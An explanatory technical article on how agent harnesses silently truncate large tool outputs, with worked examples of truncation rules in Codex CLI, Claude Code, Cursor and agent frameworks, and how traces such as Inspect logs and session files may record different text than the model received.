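# Silent truncation of large tool outputs before a language-model agent reads them

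## What lies between a tool's output and what the model reads

Silent truncation is the shortening of a tool's output before a language model reads it, with no signal that text is missing. It happens in AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools, such as a command line, a file reader or a web search, and read the results until they give an answer or stop. The harness is the code that runs the tool calls and decides what text the model reads next. Harnesses shorten long outputs on purpose, to save space and money. This can mislead a reviewer (a person or another model) who judges the agent's work from the trace, the stored record of the run. The trace may hold the whole output when the model received only a fragment, so the reviewer can credit the agent with evidence it never received, or blame it for ignoring that evidence.

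### The agent loop

A language model cannot run a command or open a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, and the developer's application runs the operation and returns the result. The model receives the developer's description of the tool and whatever result the application returns, but not the tool's code. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation and send the output to the model.

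OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, works the same way. Its harness appends each tool's output to the existing prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model requests a test run, and the output shows three failures. The model then reads the source and test files, edits the source, and runs the tests again. They pass, the model writes a sentence saying so, and the loop ends.

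Each of those results went through some processing that the session summary leaves out. A tool may return a stream of terminal text or a structured object with named fields, and the harness first turns it into plain text. If the text exceeds a length limit, the harness removes some of it. It then adds what remains to the model's next input. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) stresses that each of these steps is a design choice and can lose information.

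### Three versions of one result

A tool call can result in three different texts. The produced output is everything the tool returned. The delivered text is the part or version of that output that the harness placed in the model's input. The recorded text is the version that the trace stores.

Suppose the test command in Anthropic's example prints 200,000 characters. The output includes a warning about an outdated library near the top, an error message with the number of the faulty line somewhere in the middle, and the count of failures at the very end. The harness has a limit of 30,000 characters and keeps the first and last 15,000, which is called a head-and-tail excerpt. Separate logging code saves the first 2,000 characters of every result.

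| Version | Library warning (character 500) | Error with line number (character 90,000) | Count of failures (character 199,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced output | present | present | present |
| Delivered text | present | absent | present |
| Recorded text | present | absent | absent |

When the agent reports three failures, a reviewer with this trace finds no basis for the number and may conclude that the agent made it up. If the logging code is changed to save all 200,000 characters, the reviewer makes the opposite mistake. They find the line number in the trace and wonder why the agent spent its next two turns looking for it. In both cases, the model had no exposure to the error message, meaning that the message was not in the text delivered to it.

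The 2,000-character preview comes from a small experiment in *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), which tested whether lowering the limit on tool outputs from the default 100,000 bytes to 30,000 changed what coding agents cost. The stored records held only these previews of the tool results, so nobody could establish afterwards whether the lower limit had ever truncated anything, and Arjmandi reports the experiment as inconclusive. Sehgal and colleagues could check for truncation because their transcripts store both the full result and the text sent to the model for every call.

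The text a user sees on screen may differ from both the tool's output and what the model reads. Google's documentation for its Gemini CLI agent describes a tool result with two separate fields, one for the model and one for the interface to display. Someone who watched a run live cannot assume that the model received the same text.

### Silent to the model, silent to the reviewer

A truncation notice is a line of text or a data field that marks an output as incomplete. Truncation is silent to the model when the delivered text has no such notice, so a fragment looks like a complete output. It is silent to the reviewer when nothing in the trace shows that the model received less than the tool produced.

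A truncation can be apparent to the model but not to someone reviewing the trace, or the reverse. A harness may put a notice in the excerpt it gives the model but save only the original output in the trace. The reviewer then sees all 200,000 characters, say, with no sign that the model received fewer. A harness may also cut the output without a notice but log both versions, in which case a reviewer who compares them finds a gap that the model could not detect.

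A run is harder to reconstruct when the harness cuts output without a notice and then logs only what it delivered. The model and the reviewer see the same fragment, and both can mistake it for the full output. Sehgal and colleagues regard this as the usual case. They argue that a run log holds what the tool delivered rather than what it produced, so reading the log cannot reveal what was lost before logging.

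Truncation sometimes leaves visible damage. The harness in that study cut structured results at a fixed length. The results were in JSON, a text format that wraps named fields in brackets, and all 3,827 cut results reached the model as invalid JSON. The model could infer from a missing closing bracket that something was gone, but not what or how much. A command log cut at the end of a line lacks even that clue.

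### Why harnesses set limits

One reason is space. A model can take in only so much text at once, an amount called its context window and counted in tokens, units of roughly four characters of English. Bolin points out that the window has to hold the model's own output as well as its input, and that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. The largest windows now reach a million tokens, according to Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, but long sessions still press against them. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. In 9.7% of those sessions the harness had to compact the conversation at least once, which means replacing older material with a summary as the window fills up. (Compaction is a separate source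 of loss. It removes text that the model has already had a chance to read, whereas truncation acts before the first reading.)

Cost matters even when there is plenty of room. Each call to the model is stateless: the provider's server keeps no conversation between calls, so the harness sends everything again every time. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, write the size of the input at turn *t* as

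$$C_t = C_0 + \sum_{j<t}(o_j + r_j)$$

where $C_0$ is the starting prompt, $o_j$ is what the model wrote at turn *j* and $r_j$ is the tool result that followed. Nothing in the sum ever drops out. A result that arrives at turn 5 of a 90-turn run is part of the input at every turn from 6 to 90.

Providers reduce the cost of re-reading by caching their processing of text they have already seen and charging 5 to 10% of the normal price to read it again, but these charges still add up. At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, adding a result of 25,000 tokens (about 100,000 characters) to the input costs about 14 cents, and each later call adds roughly half a cent. After eighty more calls, re-reading has cost 44 cents, about three times the original charge, whether or not the model uses the text again. A result of 250 tokens costs about half a cent in total over the same run.

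Re-reading existing context made up 59.5% of the estimated cost of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. The median step in those sessions re-read about 119,000 tokens to add 875 new ones. In the longest sessions that Park and colleagues examined, the share reached 73%.

Harness builders also suspect that agents do not need most of this text, and some evidence supports them. In benchmark runs, Park and colleagues counted a line of tool output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. Agents used 27% of tool-output tokens and nothing at all from 36% of outputs. The measure probably understates how useful the text was, since a line that the model reads and rightly dismisses counts as unused. It also works only in hindsight, and the researchers found it extremely difficult to predict mechanically, when a result arrives, which parts the agent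 will use. A plain size limit keeps text based on its position, without trying to predict this.

Builders tend to set output limits after experience shows a need for them. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a harness whose early versions kept every output in full. Later versions move any output above 8,000 characters into a scratch file (here called a spill file) and tell the model where to find it, because outputs of that size would otherwise dominate the context.

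Because these limits usually apply to each result separately, a model can miss part of a tool's output even when its context window is almost empty. Sehgal and colleagues studied an agent that searches recordings of Linux kernel activity for the cause of a fault. Over 720 runs, the agent's largest single input filled only 5.75% of the window, yet the harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third.

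### How often cuts happen

Coding agents show a much lower rate, at least per output. Kumar and Pandey analysed 600 published runs of agents working on software problems, 150 from each combination of two harnesses (OpenHands and SWE-agent) and two models (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Minimax-M2.5). Most tool outputs in these runs are short, with a median of 118 to 286 tokens and a 90th percentile of 749 to 1,258, depending on the combination. The huge build logs that people have in mind when they argue for shortening outputs are near the 99th percentile, and the largest single outputs range from 12,854 to 33,494 tokens.

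Kumar and Pandey attribute the small outputs to the design of the tools. A command that shows one region of a file or runs one test returns a few hundred tokens even before any truncation. They ruled out truncation by the harness as the explanation, at least for SWE-agent, whose default limit of 100,000 characters is about 100 times the median output. The larger results tend to come from edits, after which the editing tool returns the surrounding code to the model. Edit results average 787 tokens, compared with 294 for reading files and running commands.

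They counted cuts by searching the outputs for the notices that the two harnesses insert. They found 518 notices among 56,164 outputs (0.92%), spread over 367 of the 600 runs (61%).

The two percentages describe the same events. A run in this sample contains about 94 tool outputs, any of which can be cut. If every output had an independent 0.92% chance of being cut, the probability of at least one cut in a run of *n* outputs would be $1 - 0.9908^n$. That gives 9% for 10 outputs, 58% for 94, which is close to the observed 61%, and 71% for 134, the median number of turns in the combination with the longest runs. The close match also means that the cuts are spread across many runs rather than concentrated in a few with enormous logs. An affected run has 1.4 notices on average. A reviewer who samples individual tool results will therefore rarely see a cut, even though more than half of runs this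 length should contain one.

The 0.92% figure is a minimum for the sample, because it counts only cuts that left a notice and misses truncation that was silent to the model. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and Kumar and Pandey warn that the leading commercial models may behave differently. The selection of runs is a larger limitation. The publishers of the original collection left out every run that reached its step limit or that the harness ended early, which would exclude an agent that rereads one giant log until its turns run out. Kumar and Pandey call the resulting bias in output sizes unbounded, so the true share of very large outputs may be higher by an unknown amount.

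The commercial sessions in *TraceLab* cannot supply the missing data. Their median of 875 new tokens per step includes user messages and older text that had fallen out of the cache, as well as tool results. Zhu and colleagues also removed the text of tool results from the public data to protect privacy, so truncation notices cannot be counted.

Output sizes can be very different outside software work. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents operate a geochemistry simulator. In a reference run on its 200 questions, 163 outputs had at most 100,000 characters and the other 37 had at least 369,000. The longest had 846,800 characters, or more than 200,000 tokens from one tool call at four characters per token. A limit of 100,000 characters would leave the 163 smaller outputs intact and remove at least 70% of each of the others.

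## Where outputs are cut and by what rules

A tool's output can lose text at several points before the model reads it. The tool itself may return only part of a file or the first few search matches. The buffer that collects a program's output may fill up. If a separate server provides the tool, that server may send one page of results at a time. The harness may then apply a general size limit to whatever arrives. Each stage works on what the previous one left, so a reviewer can't determine which text reached the model from the harness's limit alone.

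### The agent's command and the tool's own limits

The agent can discard output before any limit applies. The command `pytest | tail -20` runs a test suite and passes on only the last 20 lines it prints. In *Cursor cuts terminal output in commands*, anatoliikmt complained that the built-in agent in a February 2026 version of Cursor, a code editor, often added `head`, `tail` or `grep` to its commands, which hid the log from the user as well. Someone replied that this saves tokens and is not a bug.

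A reviewer can spot this kind of loss because the command appears in the trace. The exit code is less reliable because a Unix shell by default returns the code of the last command in a pipeline, so `pytest | tail -20` returns the success code even when tests fail.

File readers usually limit the number of lines. According to *Tools*, an unofficial guide, Claude Code's Read tool returns up to 2,000 lines by default and accepts an offset and a limit for reading further. A function at line 3,000 doesn't reach the model unless a call's offset and limit cover that line. The limit for PDF files is 20 pages at a time.

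For several months of 2026, Read could also return a short stub instead of file text. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code, the tool began deduplicating repeat reads of unchanged files on 27 March (version 2.1.86). A model that received the stub had to rely on its earlier copy of the file, which compaction might have removed. Anthropic (2026) removed the stub on 3 November, and a second read now returns the content again. A trace from the months between can therefore contain a successful read that returned only the stub.

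Search tools tend to limit the number of matches they return. A sample search tool from Vercel, a web-hosting company, returns the first matches up to a maximum and adds the total count. A plain text search lists matches in the order it searches the files, so the limit removes those in the last files, regardless of importance. An agent looking for every caller of a function can therefore miss some. The search may also have covered only part of the material. Since 4 November 2026, Claude Code's cloud sessions have told the model that a search for connectors (links to outside services) covers only part of the directory.

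Much of a web page's source is code rather than text meant for reading. Claude Code's WebFetch tool has a content limit for each page, and until version 2.1.105 (13 April 2026), styling and script code counted towards it. On pages with a lot of styling, the tool could reach the limit before it got to the text. It now strips this code first.

These losses happen before the tool returns anything, so comparing the produced output with the delivered text will not reveal them. A reviewer has to know the tool's limits or repeat the call.

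### Process buffers

The harness collects a command's output in a buffer, which can have its own limit. In April 2025, Codex CLI collected at most 10 KiB (10,240 bytes) or 256 lines, whichever came first, and ignored the rest. Output arrived in chunks, and the code rejected any chunk that would exceed the limit. Bolin (2025), in *include fractional portion of chunk that exceeds stdout/stderr limit*, describes a recursive directory listing whose first chunk was already too large, so the model received an empty output with a truncation notice and an exit code of 0. Bolin's fix kept the part of the chunk that fitted.

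A program has two output channels, standard output for results and standard error for error messages, and a shared buffer has to divide its space between them. Codex CLI originally filled a 1 MiB buffer with standard output and gave standard error whatever space remained, so a program that printed 1 MiB of ordinary output lost all its error messages. In January 2026, Bediako's *Fix* reserved two thirds of the space for standard error when the two together exceed the limit. Any of that space the error messages don't need goes to standard output.

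The new code still keeps the beginning of each channel, which limits what later stages can use. If a build prints 5 MiB to standard output and nothing to standard error, the buffer keeps the first 1 MiB. If the harness then makes a head-and-tail excerpt, the tail comes from the end of that 1 MiB, and the model reads a passage from early in the build as though it were the end.

The buffer also puts all of standard output before all of standard error. The combined text can therefore end with an error message from the program's first second, so a reviewer cannot reliably infer the order of events from their order in the text.

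### Tool servers

Many agents get additional tools from MCP servers, separate programs that communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. These servers often return long lists in pages. Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* describes a server for social-media posts with a default page of 100 objects. Claude Code refused one of the server's responses because it had 25,013 tokens and the limit was 25,000. The model received none of the posts, only an error message advising it to use pagination or filters. Cutting the response to fit the limit would have removed only 13 tokens, but the model could not mistake the refusal for a complete answer.

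Faults in the connection can also remove text. Before version 2.1.89 (1 April 2026), Claude Code passed on only the first block when a server sent an error in several blocks.

The next day's release, version 2.1.91, let a server raise the limit for its own results to as much as 500,000 characters, roughly 125,000 tokens. Anthropic gives a database schema as an example of a result that needs the space. Codex CLI instead lets the user set the limits. *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026), a third-party article on the release of 1 September, explains that each MCP tool can now have a token limit that overrides the general one. Its sample configuration allows 80,000 tokens for a code search, 4,000 for a list of chat channels and 25,000 for every tool without its own setting.

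According to the article, the server's full response first goes to any hook the user has installed, which is code that can inspect or rewrite each result, and the harness applies the limit afterward. A hook that counts the file paths in a search result will therefore include paths the model never receives. A log written by the hook can include them too, so it is not reliable evidence of what the model saw.

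### What each rule deletes

The effect of a limit depends on which part of the text it keeps. For example, a test log might have 1,000 lines of 35 bytes each, including the line break, for a total of 35,000 bytes, with one failure at line 500.

For part of 2025, Codex CLI kept at most 256 lines and 10,000 bytes, half from the beginning and half from the end. *Move shell to use truncate_text*, the code change that later replaced this rule, shows how it worked:

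1. The harness took the first 128 lines and the last 128, which here are lines 1 to 128 and 873 to 1,000. Each group has 4,480 bytes.
2. It put a notice between them giving the number of omitted lines, 744 of 1,000. The notice and its line breaks take 38 bytes.
3. It checked the total against the byte limit. The excerpt has 8,998 bytes, so nothing more had to go.

The model reads about a quarter of the log and does not receive line 500.

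With longer lines the byte limit takes effect first. For lines of *L* bytes in a log of this length, that happens when

$$256L + 38 > 10{,}000$$

which means from 39 bytes a line. At 39 bytes the excerpt is only slightly too long, and line 873 loses its first 22 bytes. At 80 bytes, the width of a traditional terminal, the beginning gets 5,000 bytes and the end gets 4,962. The model then reads lines 1 to 62 and 939 to 1,000 in full, plus fragments of two more.

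The notice still gives 744 omitted lines, because the harness calculated that number before it applied the byte limit, but 876 lines are missing or incomplete. This was the intended behaviour. One of the code's tests used 298 lines of about 265 bytes each and checked for a notice of 42 omitted lines, although fewer than 40 lines could fit in the excerpt.

Other rules give different results for the log of 35-byte lines:

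| Rule | Lines delivered in full | Failure at line 500 | Final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 256 lines or 10 KiB (Codex CLI, April 2025) | 1–256 | absent | absent |
| First and last 128 lines, up to 10,000 bytes (Codex CLI, later in 2025) | 1–128 and 873–1,000 | absent | present |
| First and last 5,000 bytes (Codex CLI's fallback limit, March 2026) | 1–142 and 859–1,000 | absent | present |
| Last 5,000 characters (sample command tool from Vercel) | 859–1,000 | absent | present |
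| 100,000 characters (SWE-agent's default) | all | present | present |

A rule that keeps only the beginning of an output deletes the outcome of a test run or build, but it keeps the first error, which in a failed compilation is often the cause of the later ones. The command tool in Vercel's sample code keeps only the end, so for a long test run it preserves the count of failures but loses the early messages.

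A head-and-tail excerpt keeps both ends of the output and drops the middle. The failure on line 500 of this log ends at byte 17,500, so a budget split evenly between head and tail would have to be at least 35,000 bytes to include all of it, which is enough for the whole log. Many test programs repeat the names of failed tests in a closing summary, and the tail would preserve those names, but a detailed error message may appear only at the point of failure.

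When a harness cuts structured data at a fixed character, whole sections can disappear, such as the second of two lists in a JSON result. Sehgal and colleagues replayed such a cut on a 33,370-character result from a real deployment of 21 containers (isolated environments that each run a program). With a limit of 6,000 characters, the cut kept 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second. They also wrote a version that removes whole rows, which in their tests kept every field and always produced valid JSON, whatever the size of the result. The model still misses the removed rows, but it receives some records of each kind.

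A spill file keeps the full text on disk, but the model sees a line that was cut from the output only if a later read of the file returns it. A reviewer has to find any such reads and check which lines they returned, because the file reader has its own limit. At 2,000 lines per read, a 5,000-line log takes three reads.

The harness can also have a second model summarise the output. *Codex CLI Context Management Research* (2026), an independent study of Codex's source code, compares five agents and lists summarisation followed by a size limit for Google's Gemini CLI. The summary can omit or reword text from any part of the output, and it may mention an error but leave out its line number or code. The comparison is not reliable for every product. It lists no truncation of tool outputs for Claude Code, but Anthropic's release notes from two weeks later describe a way for large results to avoid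 truncation.

### How the limits have changed

A truncation limit looked up a year ago may be wrong for a current run. Codex CLI has changed its rule repeatedly since April 2025, when it kept only the beginning of an output. By August it kept the first and last 128 lines, according to the developer Mario Zechner, whose complaint appears in the thread *codex truncated tool calls*. Zechner blamed the missing middle for the model "going in circles". The thread's author was less sure that it mattered much in practice, because they had seen the model choose to read small pieces of a file instead of the whole.

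On 5 October 2025, the Codex developers began telling the model how many lines each truncated output originally had. *Agent IDE* (2025), a copy of the Codex code, records this change. Users also asked for a configurable token limit, according to *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026).

*Move shell to use truncate_text* brought shell commands under such a limit. It replaced the 256-line rule with a budget in bytes or tokens, still divided between the beginning and end of the output. The harness estimates the token count by assuming four bytes per token. This fits an explanation, reported as hearsay in the Bluesky thread, that the exact tokenizer was not public and that getting a count from OpenAI's server took too long. The harness applies the limit twice, first when it formats the command's output and again when it adds the result to the conversation. The second budget is 20% larger to leave room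 for formatting.

Removing the line rule did not necessarily let more text through. *Codex CLI Context Management Research* found that in March 2026 the fallback for a model without its own setting was still 10,000 bytes. Users can choose a much higher limit. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file in Chinese, sets it to 12,000 tokens, or about 48,000 bytes, which would let the whole 1,000-line log through. *Agents Don't Paginate* uses 16,000 tokens in its sample, and the article on version 0.152.0 uses 25,000. None of these sample values is a default. So a reviewer of a Codex run needs the configuration file and the model name as well as the version number.

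Claude Code used to cut command output at 30,000 characters, but since version 2.1.2 it has saved large outputs to disk instead. In April 2026 Anthropic extended this to hook output. When a hook returns more than 50,000 characters, the model now gets a file path and a preview instead of the entire text.

Since 9 November 2026, Claude Code's notifications about background tasks have shown the model only the start and end of any command longer than 1,000 characters. The change does not shorten the command's output, but the model may need both the command and its output to understand what a task did.

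In a June 2026 build of Cursor's command-line agent, the Shell tool cut command output at 20,000 characters but created a spill file only when the output exceeded 40,000, so the text cut from outputs between those lengths was lost. The user who reported this in *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool* had learned of it from the agents themselves. Cursor confirmed the problem but gave no date for a fix.

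The 1,000-line log falls into this gap. The tool cuts 15,000 of its 35,000 characters, and the agent can recover them only by running the tests again. A 41,000-character log would have been safer because the tool would have saved all of it. Line 500 survives if the tool keeps the first 20,000 characters, but not if it keeps the first and last 10,000. The reply suggested sending the command's output to a file and reading that file, which avoids the gap because the agent creates its own spill file. It also suggested keeping output short with head or narrower filters, which prevents the harness from cutting the text but leaves the agent to choose what to discard.

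SWE-agent has a simpler rule. Kumar and Pandey noted in their study of its runs that it has a default limit of 100,000 characters. That is about ten times Codex's fallback. Two agents can run the same command on the same code and receive very different output, so comparing them partly measures their harnesses.

### Limits in frameworks

Developers who build their own agent set their own limit or use one from a framework, a library of ready-made parts for agents. These limits can be much stricter than those in the products above. In the documentation for its command-line tool, Anthropic advises developers to truncate very large outputs and gives sample code with a limit of 100 lines.

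Sehgal and colleagues read the code that cuts tool outputs in seven frameworks: langchain-core, langchain, smolagents, openai-agents, autogen-agentchat, pyautogen and crewai. Only langchain-core and smolagents have a general-purpose cut, and both delete text based on its position. The cut in langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters of a result, which covers 14 complete lines of the 1,000-line log. The cut in smolagents removes the middle of any output above 20,000 characters. Neither accounts for the text's structure, so both can break a JSON result.

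Three of the frameworks do not cut tool outputs. Sehgal and colleagues argue that this only delays the loss until the context window fills up. Having no limit does no harm, though, when outputs are short, as they typically are in coding runs.

Another framework shortens only its own tracing data, so the trace can hold less than the model received.

Sehgal and colleagues found one cut in their survey that follows the structure of the text. A component for running shell commands removes whole lines and notifies the model that it has done so. They take this as proof that a safer design is practical, though not yet the default. Their survey covers the code that frameworks supply, but developers can add their own limits, so an agent may receive incomplete outputs even if its framework makes no cuts.

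## Which version of a tool result the trace keeps

Logging code can copy a tool result before the harness shortens it, afterwards, or at a separate point with its own size limit. Two records of the same run can therefore support different conclusions about how much of the result the agent received.

### Four kinds of trace

A trace may keep only the output the tool produced, only the text delivered to the model, both, or a preview shorter than what the model read. The table shows what a reviewer can infer when searching the record of one tool call for a passage, such as an error message.

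| The trace keeps | If the passage is there | If the passage is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Produced output only | The tool returned it, but the model may not have received it | The model did not get it from this call |
| Delivered text only | The model received it | The model did not receive it, but the tool may have returned it |
| Both versions | The delivered version shows whether the model received it | The produced version shows whether the tool returned it |
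| Preview of the delivered text | The model received it | Unknown |

If the trace keeps only the output the tool produced, a reviewer has to use the truncation rule from that version and configuration of the harness to work out whether a passage reached the agent.

A trace of the delivered text shows directly what the agent received, but it doesn't reveal truncation that left no notice. Keeping both the full output and the delivered text solves this, as in the harness that Sehgal and colleagues studied.

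A preview is harder to interpret because its contents depend on which version the logging code shortened. If a command tool keeps the last 5,000 characters of the 1,000-line test log from the previous section, the model reads lines 859 to 1,000 in full. If the logging code then saves the first 2,000 characters of the original output, the trace has lines 1 to 57, none of which the model read. The last row of the table doesn't apply to such a preview, because a passage in it may never have reached the model.

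One log can contain several of these kinds at once, in different fields.

### Inspect's copies of one result

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models, can record a single command in four places. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists a sandbox event for the command, a tool event for the call, and a model event for each request to the model. The model event contains the input messages and can also hold the raw request to the provider.

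The sandbox event stores at most 100 lines of output. Inspect's general limit on tool results was 16 KB when the institute introduced it, enough for about 468 lines of the test log. A reviewer who reads only the sandbox event could miss most of what the model read.

The tool event's `result` field probably holds the text delivered to the agent, although the documentation describes it as the function's return value, which suggests the full output. The event also has a `truncated` field that records the number of bytes before and after a cut, and there would be little reason to store the original size if anyone could measure it from the full output in the log. The documentation does not settle the question, but a reviewer can by counting the bytes in `result` on any truncated call. The count will equal the first number if the log kept the full output, or be close to the second, allowing for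 a truncation notice, if it kept the delivered text.

It's safer to check the tool result in the model's input. The tool event includes the tool message's identifier, which the reviewer can use to find that message in the input of the next model event.

Even that list can differ slightly from what the provider received. Inspect lets a tool define how its result is played back to the model, and separate code converts the messages into each provider's format. This conversion appears to have left out tool errors for Groq and Mistral until 21 October 2026, the date Inspect's changelog gives for a fix that sends them to the model. In an older log, a reviewer may see an error message and wonder why the agent carried on, when the model may not have received it.

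The raw request would resolve such a case, but Inspect doesn't save it for every call. By default, it keeps raw requests only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. In a 90-turn run, the disputed turn will usually come after those first few calls. The option `--log-model-api` saves every raw request. Inspect also moves large blocks of repeated content into attachments, so a script that searches the events has to load the attachments first or it will miss text that is in the log.

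In logs from before 25 October 2026, the recorded inputs of earlier calls could also change if an agent's code edited a message in place. Code that shortened an old tool result to save space could make it look as though the model had only ever read the short version. The changelog also shows that some results from tools that Inspect provides to an outside agent program through a bridge were not subject to the size limit until 6 October.

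### Session files of coding agents

Codex CLI saves a session as a file with one JSON object per line. A tool call and its result are on separate lines that share a `call_id`, as *Codex CLI Session Forensics* (2026) explains. The result line has the type `function_call_output` and contains the result's text in its `output` field.

The source code shows where this text comes from. *Move exec command truncation into ExecCommandToolOutput (#14169)*, a change to Codex's handling of shell commands, creates three versions of a command's output:

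1. `raw_output` holds the bytes that Codex collected for this call, before truncation.
2. The response text has the exit code, the running time, an estimate of the original token count and the shortened output. Codex puts this text in the `function_call_output` object.
3. A preview for telemetry, meaning usage data for the developers, is a shortened copy of the response text.

For a shell command, `output` in the session file is the text after the first cut, which is usually what the model received. Codex applies a second limit when it adds the result to the conversation, but this limit is normally larger and should rarely remove more. However, a call can set its own token limit, and if that is higher than the conversation's limit, the second cut can remove more text. Results from other kinds of tool may be subject only to the second limit. The session line doesn't show whether Codex wrote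 it before or after applying the second limit, so a very long `output` doesn't prove that the model read all of it.

Codex estimates the original token count from the text it collected, so the estimate leaves out anything the process buffer had already discarded.

Programs that run Codex can also read a live stream of events. An example in a copy of the Codex repository shows a command's output in this stream under `aggregated_output`. The two fields may differ. Codex used to pass the truncated output to the event that marks the end of a short command, but it now passes the full collected text. A trace built from the event stream may therefore include text the model never read, even though the session file for the same run is more accurate.

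Codex can write a third record, a diagnostic trace that keeps the model's requests and responses alongside the raw terminal output. It is the only one of the three designed to show both versions of a tool result.

*Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure*, which compares the Codex and Claude Code formats, reports that Claude Code's session files record messages rather than every event and keep the text under `message.content`. Claude models receive tool results as part of the messages, so this is the field to check for the text the model received. Other fields on the same line hold the harness's own data and don't show that the model saw it. When Claude Code saves a large output to disk, the message contains only what the model received in its place. The original output is in the spill file, so a reviewer who receives only the session file doesn't have it.

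The evidence for OpenHands is less clear. Its 2024 code had a function, `truncate_content`, that removed the middle of an observation (its name for a tool result). The function was part of the code that converts events into other formats, but OpenHands' description does not specify whether the function ran when the software stored an event or when it assembled the model's input. OpenHands has since been redesigned and treats the old design as legacy, so the old function would not establish which version of a tool result the trace keeps in a run made today.

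The truncation notices that Kumar and Pandey counted in published runs can appear only in text from after the cut, so the runs with notices keep the shortened version. However, a published run may be an export of the messages, and the original event store could still hold more. A reader can check by finding an output above the limit and comparing its stored event with the message in the next request. If the event has the middle of the output and the message doesn't, the output was shortened during assembly.

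Some harnesses shorten a result after storing it. The code change *Recover from context overflow caused by oversized tool results* describes a harness that limits every result to 400,000 characters before saving it, which can still be too large for the context window. If the request fails and compaction doesn't help, the harness shortens any result that takes up more than 30% of the window in a new branch of the session, then tries again. The original branch keeps the longer text. A reviewer who opens that branch sees text that may never have been part of a successful request, and even this may be only part of what the tool produced.

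### Fields that never reach the model

Many frameworks let a tool return extra data for the application. In Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, a tool can attach `metadata` to its result, which the application can read but the model cannot. Pydantic's *Advanced Tool Features* describes a tool that clicks on a screen and sends the model a confirmation and two screenshots. The tool also puts the coordinates into the metadata as structured data. Pydantic recommends the field for logging and debugging, so it is likely to appear in a trace. Other frameworks call such data "artifacts".

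AG2's *ToolResult* object similarly has separate `raw_content` and `content` fields, and only `content` goes into the message for the model. A trace that saves the whole object keeps both fields, but the reviewer must know which one the model received. The names don't make this clear, since a reviewer could easily take "raw" to mean the text that went to the model.

A trace can also keep flags that the model never receives. In a small agent loop from Featherless, a company that hosts models, the stored message includes the tool's name and an `isError` flag. The loop removes both before it sends the request, according to Featherless' *API Reference*. If the tool's text doesn't mention the failure, the model gets no sign of the error that a reviewer would see in the stored message.

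Pydantic AI's message history can also contain files that the model never received. If a tool returns an audio recording to a model that can't process audio, Pydantic AI replaces the recording in the request with a short note giving its type, its size and the reason for leaving it out. The history keeps the recording but not the note, so a reviewer may assume that the model heard the recording.

The same history can produce different inputs within one run. Pydantic AI can try a second model if the first one fails, and it may send the file to one but not the other. The reviewer has to know which model gave the answer to establish whether that model received the file.

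Pydantic's add-on for agent harnesses shortens a long text result once and keeps the shortened form in the history, so the stored text matches what the model received. The full output survives only if the developer chose to save it to a spill file. Unlike with a long log, the history in the same family of software can hold more of a recording than the model received.

### What frameworks change after a tool server responds

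An MCP server's response can lose information without exceeding any size limit. The response may contain text, images, links, a separate structured object, an error flag and metadata, and each framework's developers choose which parts it forwards and in what form. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge on their roadmap that a server's developer cannot know which form will reach the model.

Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, passed 18 constructed tool results through four Python frameworks: OpenAI Agents, LangChain's MCP adapters, Google's Agent Development Kit and Microsoft's Agent Framework. The study compared the server's response with the object each framework gives the application and with the content it prepares for the model. For every framework except LangChain's, the study also captured the request that would have gone to the provider,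 but it did not run a model.

Patodiya counted a difference when one framework preserved the required information and another did not at the same stage. Of the 13 differences, four were in structured data, two in error flags and seven in richer content such as images and links. Google's framework preserved everything the tests required. OpenAI's preserved structured data for the application in three of four ordinary cases, but in the request to the model in only one of four. It also kept the error status for the application but left it out of the request, so a log of the application's data could show a failure that was not marked in the model's request.

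In one of the constructed results, the structured object contained the decision "deny" and the text contained "allow". By default, OpenAI's framework put "allow" in the request and kept "deny" on the application's side. A reviewer reading the application's record would think the model had ignored a refusal. An optional setting puts "deny" in the request instead, and LangChain's equivalent includes both.

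The total of 13 overstates how much information a model would lose. A framework failed the structured-data test if it turned the object into JSON text, which a language model can still read. Microsoft's framework scored zero out of four for this reason. Similarly, 18 of the 21 failures for OpenAI's framework on richer content disappear if a missing optional field is treated as empty. Other losses are more substantial. In one case, Microsoft's framework passed on a document's text but not its address, so the model would not know where the document came from.

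The 18 cases also don't show how often such changes happen in real use, and the results apply to specific versions. Still, they show why searching a whole trace for a phrase is a poor test of whether the model received it. The search can find the phrase in a field that the model never gets. Patodiya tried a checker that looked for the expected values anywhere in a result, and it missed 12 of 36 deliberate faults.

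### Size limits in tracing tools

Tracing tools can cause the opposite error by storing less than the model read. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, has a setting, `OTEL_ATTRIBUTE_VALUE_LENGTH_LIMIT`, that shortens long text values. There is no limit by default, but a company may set one for all its software to control storage costs, and the limit then applies to agent traces too. The setting does not mark values as shortened.

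Suppose the model receives the first and last 5,000 characters of the test log, but the company's limit cuts off the trace's copy at 4,096 characters, just after line 117. If the model then reports the final count of failures, which it read on line 1,000, the reviewer won't find the source of that number in the trace.

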